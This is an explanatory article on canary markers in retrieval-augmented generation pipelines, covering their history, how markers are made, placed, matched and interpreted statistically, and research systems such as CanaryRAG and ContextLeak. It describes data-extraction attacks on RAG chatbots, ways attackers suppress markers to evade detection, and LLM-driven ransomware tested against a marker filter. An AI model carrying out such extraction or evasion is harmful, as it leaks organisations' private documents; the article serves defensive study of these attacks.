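# Canary markers in retrieval pipelines: what finding one proves, and what finding none leaves open

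## What is a canary marker, and where in a retrieval pipeline can it be watched for?

A canary marker is a distinctive string or pattern that someone places in a document to notice if it later turns up somewhere else. The document may be a contract, a database record, a web page or a test question, and the marker may be as simple as a line of random characters. The method assumes that nobody would write the marker by accident, and that a second appearance must therefore come from the first.

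A retrieval pipeline, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), collects and indexes documents, fetches those relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Companies build these systems so that a general-purpose model can answer from their own files without retraining. Text moves from a file share into an index, from the index into a prompt, from the prompt into an answer, and sometimes on to another company's servers. At any of these moves, a program can compare the text with a list of registered markers. The point where it does so is a monitored boundary. A crossing occurs when marked material passes that boundary and a hit occurs when the program reports a match with a marker on its list, so either can occur without the other.

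### Origins

Mapmakers and directory publishers planted invented entries long before computers, to catch competitors who copied. One was Agloe, New York, a town made up in the 1920s and named with an anagram of two mapmakers' initials. The best-known legal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991). Feist's regional directory held 46,878 listings, of which 1,309 were identical to listings in the directory of Rural, a Kansas telephone company. Four of those were for fictitious people Rural had invented to detect copying. The four listings exposed Feist's copying, but the Court still reversed the judgment of infringement.

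Computer security adopted the same trick under the name "honeytoken". In *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner (2003) forwarded to a mailing list the message in which Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the word. He meant information that should not be flowing over a network, so that seeing it there means something is wrong. A paper Symantec (2003) published later that year gives the example of a hospital that adds a medical record for a "John F. Kennedy" who is not a patient. No employee has a reason to open the record, so anyone who does is probably looking where they should not.

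The word "canary" came separately, from a defense against buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, an attacker feeds a program more input than it has set memory aside for, and the excess overwrites the return address, which tells the program where to go next. In *StackGuard*, Cowan, Pu and colleagues had the compiler put a random "canary" word, named after the Welsh miner's bird, beside that address and add code to check the word before the program used the address. The canary detects an overflow but doesn't prevent it. If the word has changed, the program shuts down because an unknown amount of its memory is already corrupt.

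Cowan and colleagues assume that the address is intact if and only if the canary is, and they acknowledge that this is not true in general. It holds for buffer overflows because such an attack writes bytes in one unbroken run and can hardly reach the address without overwriting the canary. A language model, however, can repeat the sentences before and after a marker and leave out the marker itself, which causes much of the trouble with markers in retrieval pipelines.

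### Kinds of marker

The simplest kind of canary marker is a random string, which a plain text search will find. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they act, uses AGENTFAIRBENCH-CANARY-2f9c1a, a label followed by six random characters. The string appears in the project's public repository and on every item in the unpublished part of the test.

A bait credential or one-time web address also has to look useful. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser recommends Canarytokens, a free service that issues web addresses, host names and Amazon cloud keys that have no legitimate use. The owner leaves them where an intruder would look, such as a backup file of passwords.

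Invented facts, such as Rural's four subscribers or the Kennedy record, can survive rewording because they are identified by what they state. A check for them has to recognise meaning, so *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing AI agents to their owners, suggests a small text classifier instead of a string search. Invented facts also put a falsehood into the collection, a problem the other kinds of marker mostly avoid, and a retrieval pipeline may serve that falsehood to an employee as an answer. An invented fact can also become true, as happened when a general store took the name Agloe from the map and made the trap a real place.

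A watermark is a statistical pattern spread across a text's word choices, so a detector runs a significance test over a whole passage instead of matching a string. SynthID-Text, one such scheme, adds the pattern as a language model writes the text.

### Markers that wait and markers that report

A random string can sit in a stolen file for years, and nobody will learn of it unless someone searches the right place. Using a bait credential means contacting a service that the owner watches, so the owner can detect the use without searching for the file.

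In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting files of fake Amazon credentials on decoy servers. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on Amazon's AI service. The same operator took 53 sets over six days. In the last run, the attempt to use the credentials came from a machine that had never touched the decoys, and only the credentials themselves linked it to the theft.

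Depending on its type, an alert from such a marker can give the time, the internet address and the software that made the request. But a thief who copies the file and never tries the key triggers no alert, because the marker records only use. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, add that callbacks fail when the copy stays offline, when the traffic is anonymised, or when a service strips active content from uploads, as AI services typically do. They prefer a passive marker and a check for it where content enters the AI service.

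Reporting markers also go off for ordinary reasons. Zeltser calls planted web addresses the noisiest kind, because people click on links and because document indexers and automated build systems fetch any address they come across. A retrieval pipeline contains a document indexer, so if a company puts a one-time address in its own files, its own software may be the first to fetch it.

### One document's route

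*From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (De Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a working pipeline at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity producer whose staff have to search thousands of pages of regulatory filings. The paper is not about markers, but suppose the company's security staff put one random string into the middle of an engineering study of about ten pages, or 6,400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and then added the study to the collection.

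**Collection.** The study arrives as a file. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, place the first of their two trust boundaries here, because an outsider may have written the file and the system will keep it. A check at this boundary can examine the whole file, including its metadata, and usually a record of the folder or website it came from. It can also catch incoming text that other people have marked. Software then converts the file to plain text. Marks stored in the file format tend to disappear at that point, as Raz and colleagues note, so a check after conversion may miss marks that an earlier check could find.

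**Splitting.** The pipeline cuts the text into chunks, which it stores and fetches as units. At Ontario Power Generation these run to 500–800 tokens, so the study becomes between eight and thirteen chunks, only one of which contains the marker. A cut might also fall inside the marker, leaving two halves that match nothing. Overlapping the chunks prevents this. The default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference is 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 shared between neighbours, so any short string survives whole in at least one chunk and usually in two. A check after splitting examines each chunk along with any labels the system attached, such as the exhibit and the year.

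**Indexing.** Many pipelines store each chunk in two searchable forms, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as sparse and dense. The sparse form records terms and works well for exact matches, such as identification numbers. The dense form is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Staff can search for the canary string in the stored text or, if the software keeps it as a term, in the sparse index, but string matching does not work on the embedding. Checking the index shows which marked chunks the system holds. At this stage, no chunk has been sent anywhere.

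**Retrieval.** When an employee asks a question, the system scores chunks by meaning and by keyword, re-ranks the best and keeps the highest-ranked. In the first version of the Ontario system, these came to 15,000–25,000 tokens, or roughly twenty to fifty chunks at the stated chunk sizes. OpenAI's file-search tool returns at most twenty chunks by default. A check at this step has access to both the question and the fetched chunks, so a hit can show which question retrieved the marked passage. A question about another part of the study may retrieve only unmarked chunks. The marker adds little at this step because the company's system can still identify every chunk by its label. It becomes more useful once the text is separated from those labels.

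**Prompt assembly** happens next, when the system pastes the chunks, the question and its standing instructions into one text for the model. Nouyep and colleagues put their second trust boundary here, since anything an attacker has planted in the collection can now influence the answer. A check at this point can cover the full, exact text the model is about to receive. Defenders can also add markers at this stage. Xie, Zhang and colleagues do this in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, using random strings that should never appear in an honest answer.

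If another company runs the model, sending the prompt also sends the study outside the organization. The provider could check for the marker when the prompt arrives. Raz and colleagues design a filter for that point, and *Who Owns This Agent?* has the provider search the inputs of active sessions. Both methods depend on the provider's cooperation. Material may also leave the organization at more than one point. Ontario Power Generation sends charts and figures to a second model hosted in Canada, because its main provider's image service did not meet Canadian rules on where data may go.

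**Generation.** A check at this stage can search only the model's answer. The string may appear if the answer quotes the marked passage in full, but a paraphrase can reveal the study's main finding without it. This is more likely in later versions of the Ontario system, where a subordinate agent reads a whole document and only its summary enters the main agent's prompt. The string may well reach the subordinate agent but not the main one.

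*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts delivery of the response as a separate stage after generation. The distinction is useful because filters and formatting can alter an answer between the two stages. Checking the final text for the marker covers what the employee receives, but not what the employee then pastes into an email.

A canary marker can be watched for in outgoing tool calls, since many pipelines now let the model query a database or call an outside service. According to *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), agents often put credentials in the structured arguments of such calls rather than in prose. A check on the answer's text therefore does not cover these calls.

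### Three inferences

People are inclined to draw three conclusions from checks like these, and each asks more of the marker than the one before.

The most reasonable inference from a hit is that marked material passed through the point where the marker appeared. Sellers of decoy credentials claim more. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) for one such product states, "Its use is not evidence of an intrusion; it is the intrusion." The 2003 Symantec paper was more cautious. It allowed that an employee who copies a bait file may simply be confused, and it called for other evidence of intent. A hit is usually enough to infer that marked material passed through, but wrongdoing has to be shown separately, because an indexer that follows every link can also cause a hit.

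The second conclusion is that text with no hit is harmless. A marker check can't establish this because it only compares text with a list of markers, and a document that an attacker wrote last week is unlikely to contain any of them. Even when the company's own study is split into chunks that don't overlap, at least seven in eight contain no marker.

A pipeline can also check for a marker at quarantine, where it holds a document back from retrieval under some rule until someone has reviewed it. Quarantining a document is not evidence that everything in it is false. For example, a rule that quarantines any directory containing one of Rural's invented subscribers would correctly pick out Feist's, but it would also hold back 46,874 other listings without showing that any of their telephone numbers was wrong.

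## How is a marker made, planted and recognised?

To mark the engineering study in the Ontario example, the company's security staff would generate a random value, record it in a private register, place it in the document, search for it at the boundaries they monitor and log whatever the search finds. Careless mistakes in generating or recording the value tend to go unnoticed until the last step, when somebody has to explain where a hit came from.

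### The value and the register

The value should come from a random number generator, because people who make up a string tend to pick words and dates that other people also use. Xie and colleagues add that it should form no meaningful word and should not already occur in the collection, which a quick search can confirm. The random part of *AgentFairBench*'s token has six characters, while *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses 64. The more text the owner means to search, the longer the value has to be to keep chance matches rare.

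The register links each value to a document, a route and a date. A route is the path one copy takes, such as into the index, to a supplier or onto a public web page. If two copies carry the same value, a hit can't show which one it came from.

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, kept a large register of this kind to find out which scrapers (programs that copy web pages) supply which AI chatbots. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks for details such as a home town. Each new visitor received a unique set of details and saw the same set on later visits. A database recorded which visitor had received which set. The sites drew an average of 592 distinct visitors each. After two months, the researchers asked chatbots about the invented people and companies and checked the details in the answers against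 the database.

Because these markers were ordinary names, words and numbers, some were ambiguous. Two visitors received the same first name. One marker could sit inside another, as "Port" does in "West Port". A chatbot that gave 2024 as the end of its training data would match the marker "2024". Seiden and colleagues discarded all such matches and ignored any scraper linked to a chatbot by only one detail from one site. Software could prevent the first two problems by rejecting any new marker that equals, contains or sits inside an existing one.

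The register has to stay out of the collection. If it is in a folder the pipeline indexes, the pipeline will hold every marker the company owns, and a hit will no longer point to any particular document.

If a marker register is private, outsiders may also suspect that its owner added an entry after the fact. *AgentFairBench* addresses a similar problem with its unpublished test items by publishing a cryptographic hash of each item (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes) and another hash of the whole list. Outsiders can use these hashes to confirm that nobody has swapped the items since. A company could likewise publish a single hash of its marker register on the day it plants the markers.

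### What a keyed code or a signature adds

Nobody can tell a genuine random marker from an invented one without access to the register. A keyed code, or HMAC, removes part of that difficulty. It is a short code computed from a secret key and a message, which in this case is the document's identifier. The same key and identifier always give the same code, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid code without the key. Raz and colleagues compute it as follows:

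marker = first 16 bytes of HMAC-SHA256(organisation's key, file identifier)

If the register is lost, the owner can recompute a marker as long as the key and the file identifiers survive. An outsider can't forge a marker that passes the check. An AI provider that screens uploads for the marker needs either the key, which would also let it produce valid markers, or a list of valid codes, which it has to keep current. Raz and colleagues tested a list of ten million entries.

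A digital signature uses a private key to make the marker and a public key to check it. The provider stores one 32-byte public key for each organisation and can verify every marker that organisation ever issues, but can't make one. The drawback is that the signed marker takes up 70 bytes with its header, against 18 for the keyed code. The extra length matters when the marker is hidden in the wording of generated text, because a longer marker needs more text. In the timing tests by Raz and colleagues, 82% of markers hidden this way decoded correctly with the signature, compared with 99% with the keyed code.

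Their signed marker identifies the file by only four bytes, which allow about 4.3 billion values. Among 10,000 files, there is roughly a 1% chance that at least two share an identifier and therefore a marker, so the register should check for duplicates here too.

Raz and colleagues also ran their four decoders on 100 unmarked documents under both schemes. None of the 800 attempts produced a valid marker. The decoder for markers hidden in wording returned a candidate every time, because it can extract bytes from any text, but verification rejected all 200 candidates.

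Neither method stops copying. If someone copies a genuine marker from one document into another, it still verifies. The check shows that somebody with the key made the marker, but not who put it in the document.

### Placing it

A marker's position determines which excerpts will carry it. Seiden and colleagues spread their ten details across each page in case a scraper or chatbot cut part of the text. A single string in the middle of a ten-page study, as in the Ontario example, protects very little of it. A marker in every chunk covers more but adds clutter to the text that the model reads.

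*AgentFairBench* leaves its published items unmarked to serve as control text for the search. It deliberately includes the token in its public repository, so that anyone who copies the repository into a training set also copies the token. A model that reproduces the token may therefore have learned it from the repository or from leaked test items. The paper proposes to distinguish the two by asking whether the model's makers had access to the repository, but that is hard to rule out for a public website. A second token, used only on the unpublished items, would have been a simpler way to tell.

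### Searching for it

Exact matching searches for the marker as an unbroken run of characters. It is fast and easy to explain, but it fails if the case of a letter changes or a line break splits the marker.

To handle such changes, the program normalises the text and the marker, which means converting both to a standard form before comparing them, for instance by putting everything in lower case and reducing each run of spaces and line breaks to one space. A stricter rule deletes everything except letters and digits, which also rejoins a marker split by a hyphen. The program has to search for markers hidden in unusual space characters before it normalises the text, because normalisation can erase them.

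Approximate matching allows for wrong characters as well. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. *AgentFairBench* combines the methods in two stages. The first looks for an exact match after ignoring case and collapsing spaces. The second slides a window of the token's length along the text and computes, for each position,

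similarity = 1 − lev(w, t) / max(|w|, |t|)

where w is the text in the window, t is the token, lev is the edit distance and the bars denote length. The program flags a submission if the highest similarity reaches 0.85. The token has 28 characters, so four edits give 0.857 and pass, while five give 0.821 and fail.

To measure false alarms, the developers ran the test on 528 strings (68,056 characters) from benchmark profiles and model outputs whose prompts had never contained the token. The test flagged none of them, and the highest similarity was 0.308. Zero flags in 528 strings would alone be consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, but the gap between 0.308 and the 0.85 threshold suggests that the true rate on ordinary text is far lower. The error analysis does not report how often the test would miss a model that had trained on the token.

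The threshold also has a weakness that would not show up with ordinary text. The fixed label takes up 22 of the token's 28 characters, so the correct label followed by six wrong characters scores 0.79, and getting two of the six right lifts the score over the threshold. If the developers issued a different six-character ending for each route, about one pair of tokens in twenty would be similar enough for the second stage to confuse them. An owner who wants approximate matching should therefore compare the random part separately or make it much longer than the label.

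### Logging the hit

A useful log entry records the time, the boundary, the register entry and the kind of match. It also keeps the surrounding text, so that a reviewer can see whether the marker arrived alone or with other text from the study.

The log should also include the input. Feng and Stiller (*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, 2026) point out that a test that examines only the output will also count protected text the user typed into the prompt as a leak. An employee who pastes a marked paragraph into a question can cause a hit in the answer even if retrieval never fetched the study.

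The way a test is run can also affect its result. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and checked whether prompts would bring them out. Processing the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict for one of 48 combinations of secret and model. Running the prompts one at a time again, in the same order, reproduced every output. Anyone who wants to repeat a test therefore needs a record of how it was run.

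Raz and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a simulated file share with 288 files, two of which carried markers. They released ransomware that uses a language model to pick its targets, and placed a program between the two to check requests for markers. With the check off, the ransomware encrypted files and wrote a ransom note. In the two runs with the check on, one for each way of hiding the marker, the program found a marker after 63 and 113 seconds, when the ransomware submitted file contents for analysis. The program then refused all further requests, and the ransomware encrypted nothing in either run. Each condition ran only once, and the ransomware sent the text unaltered.

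### CanaryRAG, a complete system

Xie and colleagues presented CanaryRAG at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. It is meant to catch users who try to copy a company's document collection by repeatedly questioning its chatbot. The system adds random strings only when it assembles the prompt, so it doesn't change the stored documents, the index or the model.

The strings go into each retrieved chunk, and a model that copies its source text will tend to copy them too. They don't need to be secret or differ between documents, because a hit only has to show that the model is copying. A hit therefore doesn't identify the document unless the operator adds a register of the kind described above.

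Xie and colleagues compared marker positions. When users tried to avoid detection, markers between chunks led to detection in 88.4% of attempts, markers at the start of each sentence in 94.1%, and markers at the end of sentences in 93.0%. With markers at the end, however, a whole sentence is output before detection.

**The sliding window.** A chatbot usually sends its answer to the user piece by piece, so a check that waits for the full answer comes too late. CanaryRAG divides the stream of tokens into consecutive buffers B₁, B₂ and so on. The buffer length is at least that of the longest marker. The system then searches two neighbouring buffers at a time:

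Wᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ‖ Bᵢ

The double bar means the second buffer directly follows the first. Suppose a marker is eight tokens long and each buffer holds ten. If the marker begins at the seventh token of one buffer, its first four tokens fall in that buffer and its last four in the next. Neither buffer contains the whole marker, but the window over both does. If the system finds no marker in Wᵢ, it releases Bᵢ₋₁ to the user. If it finds one, it stops the answer.

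The formula starts with the second buffer, so an answer short enough to fit in one buffer needs its own check. The comparison works on tokens, and software can split the same characters into different tokens depending on the characters beside them. Searching the decoded text as well would cover that case.

A user who knows about the markers may try to keep them out of the answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second prompt at the same time, on a small separate model. This prompt contains the user's question, a retrieved chunk with its markers and an instruction meant to make the model reproduce them. The user never sees the output. In most settings the system tolerates one marker missing from it and raises an alarm if more are missing. Because both prompts include the user's question, wording that suppresses the markers in the answer will probably suppress them in the second output too, where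 their absence can raise the alarm.

In tests on a collection of medical texts, the first path alone detected 98.2% of ordinary extraction attempts, but only 51.8% of attempts that used one method of avoiding it and 23.4% of attempts that used another. Adding the second path raised these figures to 99.2%, 94.1% and 95.6%.

**The leakage test.** Xie and colleagues built three small retrieval pipelines, each with 500 chunks and a different language model of three to eight billion parameters. They attacked each pipeline with two automated extraction programs, Pirates and RAG-Thief, which started from ten on-topic prompts and had up to 1,500 attempts. A chunk counted as recovered if the output closely resembled it in both wording and meaning. The table gives the share of chunks recovered, with results for two other defenses for comparison: summarising the chunks before the model sees them, and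 RAGFort, which reorganises the index and restricts what the model can write.

| Collection | Attack | No defense | Summaries | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Pirates | 97.4% | 76.0% | 50.2% | 1.6% |
| Medical | RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% |
| Wikipedia | Pirates | 78.4% | 67.0% | 42.4% | 5.4% |
| Wikipedia | RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% |
| Biomedical | Pirates | 71.0% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
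| Biomedical | RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% |

On average, CanaryRAG cut recovery by about 96%. The attackers could continue after every alarm, so a company that blocked them would probably lose less. But the measure counts only close copies, so an answer that reveals the study's main finding in new words doesn't count as recovery. Xie and colleagues say they aim to prevent the reconstruction of whole collections, not to protect individual facts.

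The false-alarm rate on harmless questions was between 0.08% and 0.15%, and the quality of the answers hardly changed. At the higher rate, a company that handles 10,000 harmless questions a day would wrongly interrupt about 15 answers. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms within a set number of questions. If the threshold were three alarms in 100 questions and false alarms were independent, an honest user would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being blocked. Independence is doubtful for an engineer who looks up the exact wording of regulations for work, since the same kind of request could set off the alarm each time.

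The system needed 1.9 times the computation of an undefended pipeline, compared with 3.25 times for RAGFort and 4.8 times for summaries. Users noticed little delay because the two paths run in parallel. The second path's model stays the same size whatever model writes the answers, so the relative increase in computation should be smaller for a company that uses a larger model to write answers.

### Controls

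CanaryRAG's second path runs a positive control with every question, creating a situation in which a marker should appear and checking that it does. Any marker test needs a similar control. For the Ontario study, staff could send a second marked document through the same file conversion, splitting and retrieval, ask a question that should bring up the marked passage, and see whether the check at the boundary reports it. Typing the marker directly into the search program would show only that the search program works.

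One successful control doesn't show how often the check fails. Feng and Stiller could measure that because they had recorded the responses to all 4,096 prompts for each planted secret, so they knew which secrets could leak. Thirty combinations of secret and model leaked. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of those thirty combinations.

A test also needs material that should produce no hit. This can be unmarked documents, like the clean items in *AgentFairBench*, or markers that the owner draws and registers but never releases. If an unreleased marker turns up, either the search is matching things it shouldn't or the register has leaked. Seiden and colleagues used the size of their word lists to estimate how often a chatbot would produce a planted detail by accident. They could have counted such accidents directly if they had also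 drawn a set of details from the same lists and never shown it to any visitor.

Using a different marker for each route helps show which copy of a document leaked. Suppose the company puts one marker in the copy it indexes and another in the copy it sends to a contractor. If only the contractor's marker appears on a website, the indexed copy is unlikely to be the source. This works only if nobody mixes up the copies, so the register needs to record each marker's route and date as well as its document.

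### ContextLeak, an audit with several kinds of marker

Choi and colleagues measured how much a user could learn about private examples that a system puts into a language model's prompt to show it how to do a task. Each trial started with 20 examples. With a probability of one half, they replaced one of these with a marked example, so the unmarked trials served as controls. They then sent a fixed question and judged from the output alone whether the marker had been in the prompt. An accuracy of 50% means no detectable leakage, and 100% means complete leakage. Each attack had 100 trials, and guessing would get at least 60 of them right about 3% of the time, so a result slightly above 50% is weak evidence of leakage.

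They tried three kinds of marker:

- 64 random hexadecimal digits
- 16 rare word fragments in a row
- a false statement, such as "The sun rises in the west"

They paired these markers with different questions. One presented the marked example and asked the model to complete it, another asked whether that exact string was in the prompt, and a third asked about any out-of-place string without quoting it. Across Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1, the random digits worked most consistently with the first two questions, except that Llama did well with them only when it had to complete the example. Automatically refining the questions improved the results only slightly.

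Choi and colleagues then tested defenses. Some were instructions in the prompt, and the strongest had GPT-5 inspect each answer and withhold it if it revealed private information. That inspection stopped a conventional attack that ordered the model to print its private examples, but the audit still found complete leakage on all three models under each defense. In the classification tests, the audit asked the model only for a label, 1 if the marker was present and 0 if it was not. The label depended entirely on whether the marked example was in the prompt, but it was a single digit, so it contained no private text for an inspector or a string search to find.

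They also audited methods based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. The limit is a number called ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The auditor's success gives a lower bound on it:

ε ≥ max{ log(TPR/FPR), log((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) }

TPR is the share of marked trials that the auditor correctly identifies, and FPR is the share of unmarked trials that the auditor wrongly calls marked. An auditor who recognises 80% of marked trials and wrongly flags 10% of unmarked ones has shown that ε is at least log 8, or about 2.1, ignoring sampling error. The bound can't be calculated without unmarked trials, because they are needed to measure FPR.

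Measured leakage rose with the designers' theoretical ε, as it should, but then levelled off. The methods divide the examples into ten groups, get a separate answer from each and merge the answers with added noise. Only one group can contain the marker, so merging partly hides it even without noise. When Choi and colleagues used a single group, the gap between the measured and theoretical values closed. Both methods performed worse than an unprotected model, even at the weakest privacy setting.

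These results came from conditions that favoured the auditor, who saw the merged result before the system turned it into a final answer. The marked example, when used, also went straight into the material for the prompt. In a retrieval pipeline, a marked chunk must first rank high enough for the system to fetch it, so an audit should record in each trial whether the system fetched it. Otherwise a failed retrieval would look like a successful defence.

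## What does a recognised marker prove?

Suppose the AI provider behind the Ontario pipeline reports a hit on the marker in the engineering study. The hit supports only the claim that the marker, either alone or within other material, had reached the boundary where it was detected by the time in the log. The software recognises only the string, so anyone who typed it into a prompt would cause the same hit. The register gives the date staff generated the marker, so it must have arrived between that date and the time in the log.

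### The likelihood ratio

Whether the study itself crossed is a matter of probability. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(hit | crossing) / P(hit | no crossing)

The prior odds are staff's estimate, before the hit, of the odds that marked material crossed. The posterior odds are the odds after the hit. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the probability of a hit if marked material crossed, which is the check's sensitivity. Its denominator is the probability of a hit if none crossed, whether through coincidence, a marker someone typed in or a faulty log.

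With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a probability of 0.001 for a hit without a crossing, the likelihood ratio is 600. A hit then raises the probability of a leak from one in ten to 98.5% if staff already suspected one, but from one in 10,000 to only about 6% if they had no grounds for suspicion.

The 0.001 is the chance that a document produces a hit when its text has not crossed. Reading it as the chance that this particular hit is false makes the second figure look wrong. If a company monitors 10,000 marked documents for a month and text from one of them crosses, it should expect 0.6 hits from that document and about ten false hits from the other 9,999. A hit from routine monitoring of a large collection therefore needs more checking than a hit on a document already under suspicion.

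### Chance matches

Coincidence is the easiest part of the bottom line to calculate. If a marker has b random bits, any given stretch of text has at most a 2^−b chance of equalling it. A search that compares K registered markers with M positions in the text makes M × K comparisons, so

expected chance matches ≤ M × K × 2^−b

This requires only that the marker be drawn at random and without reference to the text, which doesn't have to be random itself.

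A 128-bit marker is 32 hexadecimal digits long. With a million such markers and 10^15 positions, which is roughly 40 billion documents the length of the engineering study, the expected number of chance matches is about 3 × 10^−18. With 1,000 32-bit markers, which have eight digits each, and only a billion positions, the expected number is about 233, and a security team would waste time investigating text unrelated to its documents. Each extra digit divides the expected number by 16, so lengthening these markers to 64 bits would reduce it to about 5 × 10^−8.

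Approximate matching reduces that margin. If the program accepts one wrong digit in eight, 121 strings count as a match instead of one, and the 233 becomes about 28,000. With 32 digits, accepting up to four wrong digits makes about 1.8 billion strings count as a match, but the first case still gives only about five chance matches in a billion such searches.

The formula for the probability of a chance match should include only randomly drawn bits. *AgentFairBench* puts the probability of its token appearing by chance at any one position at about 2 in 10^34, but this figure treats the fixed label as random, along with the six characters after it.

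No formula gives the false-match rate for markers based on meaning, so their designers have to measure it. *Who Owns This Agent?* planted sets of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page, and counted a match when a classifier found enough of them in one session. With five properties planted and nobody trying to evade the check, the classifier matched 96.9% of marked web pages and 10.6% of unmarked ones, a likelihood ratio of about 9. For conversations the rates were 96.4% and 1.5%, a ratio of about 64.

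A stricter rule for conversations required at least six of nine planted properties. It recognised 79% of marked conversations and matched 0.2% of unmarked ones. A marked conversation was therefore nearly 400 times as likely to match, but the rule would still pick out about two of every 1,000 unmarked conversations. In the paper's method, the AI provider therefore produces a ranked list of candidate sessions for people to review.

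### Why longer markers stop helping

Coincidence is only one way to get a hit without a crossing. Call its probability c, and let r be the probability that something else produces the hit, such as a leaked register. Then

P(hit | no crossing) = c + r(1 − c)

This can never be smaller than r. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and r at 0.001, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 600, however long the marker is. The table shows how quickly the ratio approaches this limit as the marker gets longer, for one marker and a billion positions.

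| Random bits | Probability of a chance match | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 0.0009 | 314 |
| 48 | 0.000004 | 598 |
| 64 | 5 × 10^−11 | 600 |
| 128 | 3 × 10^−30 | 600 |

Making the marker longer than 48 bits adds almost nothing to what a match proves in this search. DNA laboratories face the same limit. Two unrelated people may share a profile only once in a billion comparisons, but a laboratory that mixes up its samples will report false matches far more often.

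Perfect sensitivity would raise the ratio only from 600 to 1,000, while cutting r to a tenth would raise it to 6,000. It is therefore more useful to keep the register private and the logs clean than to make the check more sensitive.

r is hard to measure. A company could register 3,000 markers, release none of them and wait. If none turned up, the usual statistical rule would put the rate of false hits below 0.1% with 95% confidence. That estimate is sound for faults in the search program that affect markers one at a time. But a thief who copies the register gets all 3,000 at once, so for that risk the test is only a single observation. Because the 0.001 is partly a judgment, repeating the calculation with 0.01 is a useful check on whether the conclusion still holds. For the staff who already suspected a leak, the probability would fall from 98.5% to 87%.

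### Other ways to get a hit

The study may have reached the AI provider from another copy. A contractor may have uploaded the original file, or an employee may have pasted in a page from an old email. Using a separate marker for each route distinguishes these cases, and the retrieval log can help where there are no separate markers. The index is the likely source if the pipeline fetched the marked chunk a second before the hit, but staff should look for another source if it fetched nothing from the study all day.

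A leaked or replayed marker is harder to deal with. Someone who has seen the string can paste it anywhere, perhaps to flood the security team with false alarms or to incriminate a colleague, and a keyed code or signature will still verify. The best check is the text around the marker. If 300 words of the study arrived with it, a leaked register is a poor explanation, because the register doesn't contain those words. A marker that arrives without any of the study's text is consistent with a leak.

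A hit on a second marker in the study adds very little evidence against the explanation that someone stole the register, because the thief would have both markers. The two ratios could be multiplied, giving 360,000, only if false hits on the markers were unrelated. Keeping the markers in separate registers, controlled by different people, would restore some of the benefit of using two.

Timing can also make replay harder. In the protocol of *Who Owns This Agent?*, an investigator generates the marker only after receiving a complaint about an AI agent, keeps it secret and notes when the agent reads it. The AI provider then searches only the sessions active around that time. To plant false evidence, someone would have to learn the new marker and use it within the same short window.

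A marker can appear in logs without having crossed a boundary. A positive control leaves its marker there. An alert that prints the matched string creates a new file that the next search will match, and an analyst who pastes the string into a chatbot to ask what it is may cause a second hit at the provider. Staff can prevent most of this by using separate values for tests and by having alerts record the register entry instead of the string. They should also trace every hit back to the original traffic before treating it as a crossing.

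A language model that learned the marker in training may also write it from memory. The pipeline's check on answers can therefore find the marker even if retrieval fetched nothing.

### The BIG-bench canary string

BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) is a collection of tasks for testing language models, published in 2022. Each task contains the same canary string, which *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes as a GUID, a long identifier that software uses to label things uniquely. Developers are supposed to exclude any document containing the string from their training data. The string is far too long for a model to produce by chance, so a model that reproduces it without looking it up must have trained on text that included it.

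*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that an unexpected canary in the output "strongly indicates" memorised training data. That interpretation is sound, but people often go further than it supports and conclude that the model trained on the test questions.

In November 2025 Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably output the string. She inferred that Google had probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data. Her follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, adds Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three earlier models that did the same: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

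According to the follow-up, bloggers include the string in posts about AI testing. Designers of other benchmarks build it into their own, longer canaries, so that a developer who filters for BIG-bench will also remove the new benchmark's questions. A model can therefore learn the string from a page that contains no BIG-bench task.

Google's filtering makes this likely. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company searches its training data for the contents of benchmarks and doesn't filter by canary. Blair thinks searching by content is the weaker method, because it misses benchmarks that Google didn't think to look for. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is the stronger one, because it catches a test question whether or not the canary is beside it. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model, favours using both methods.

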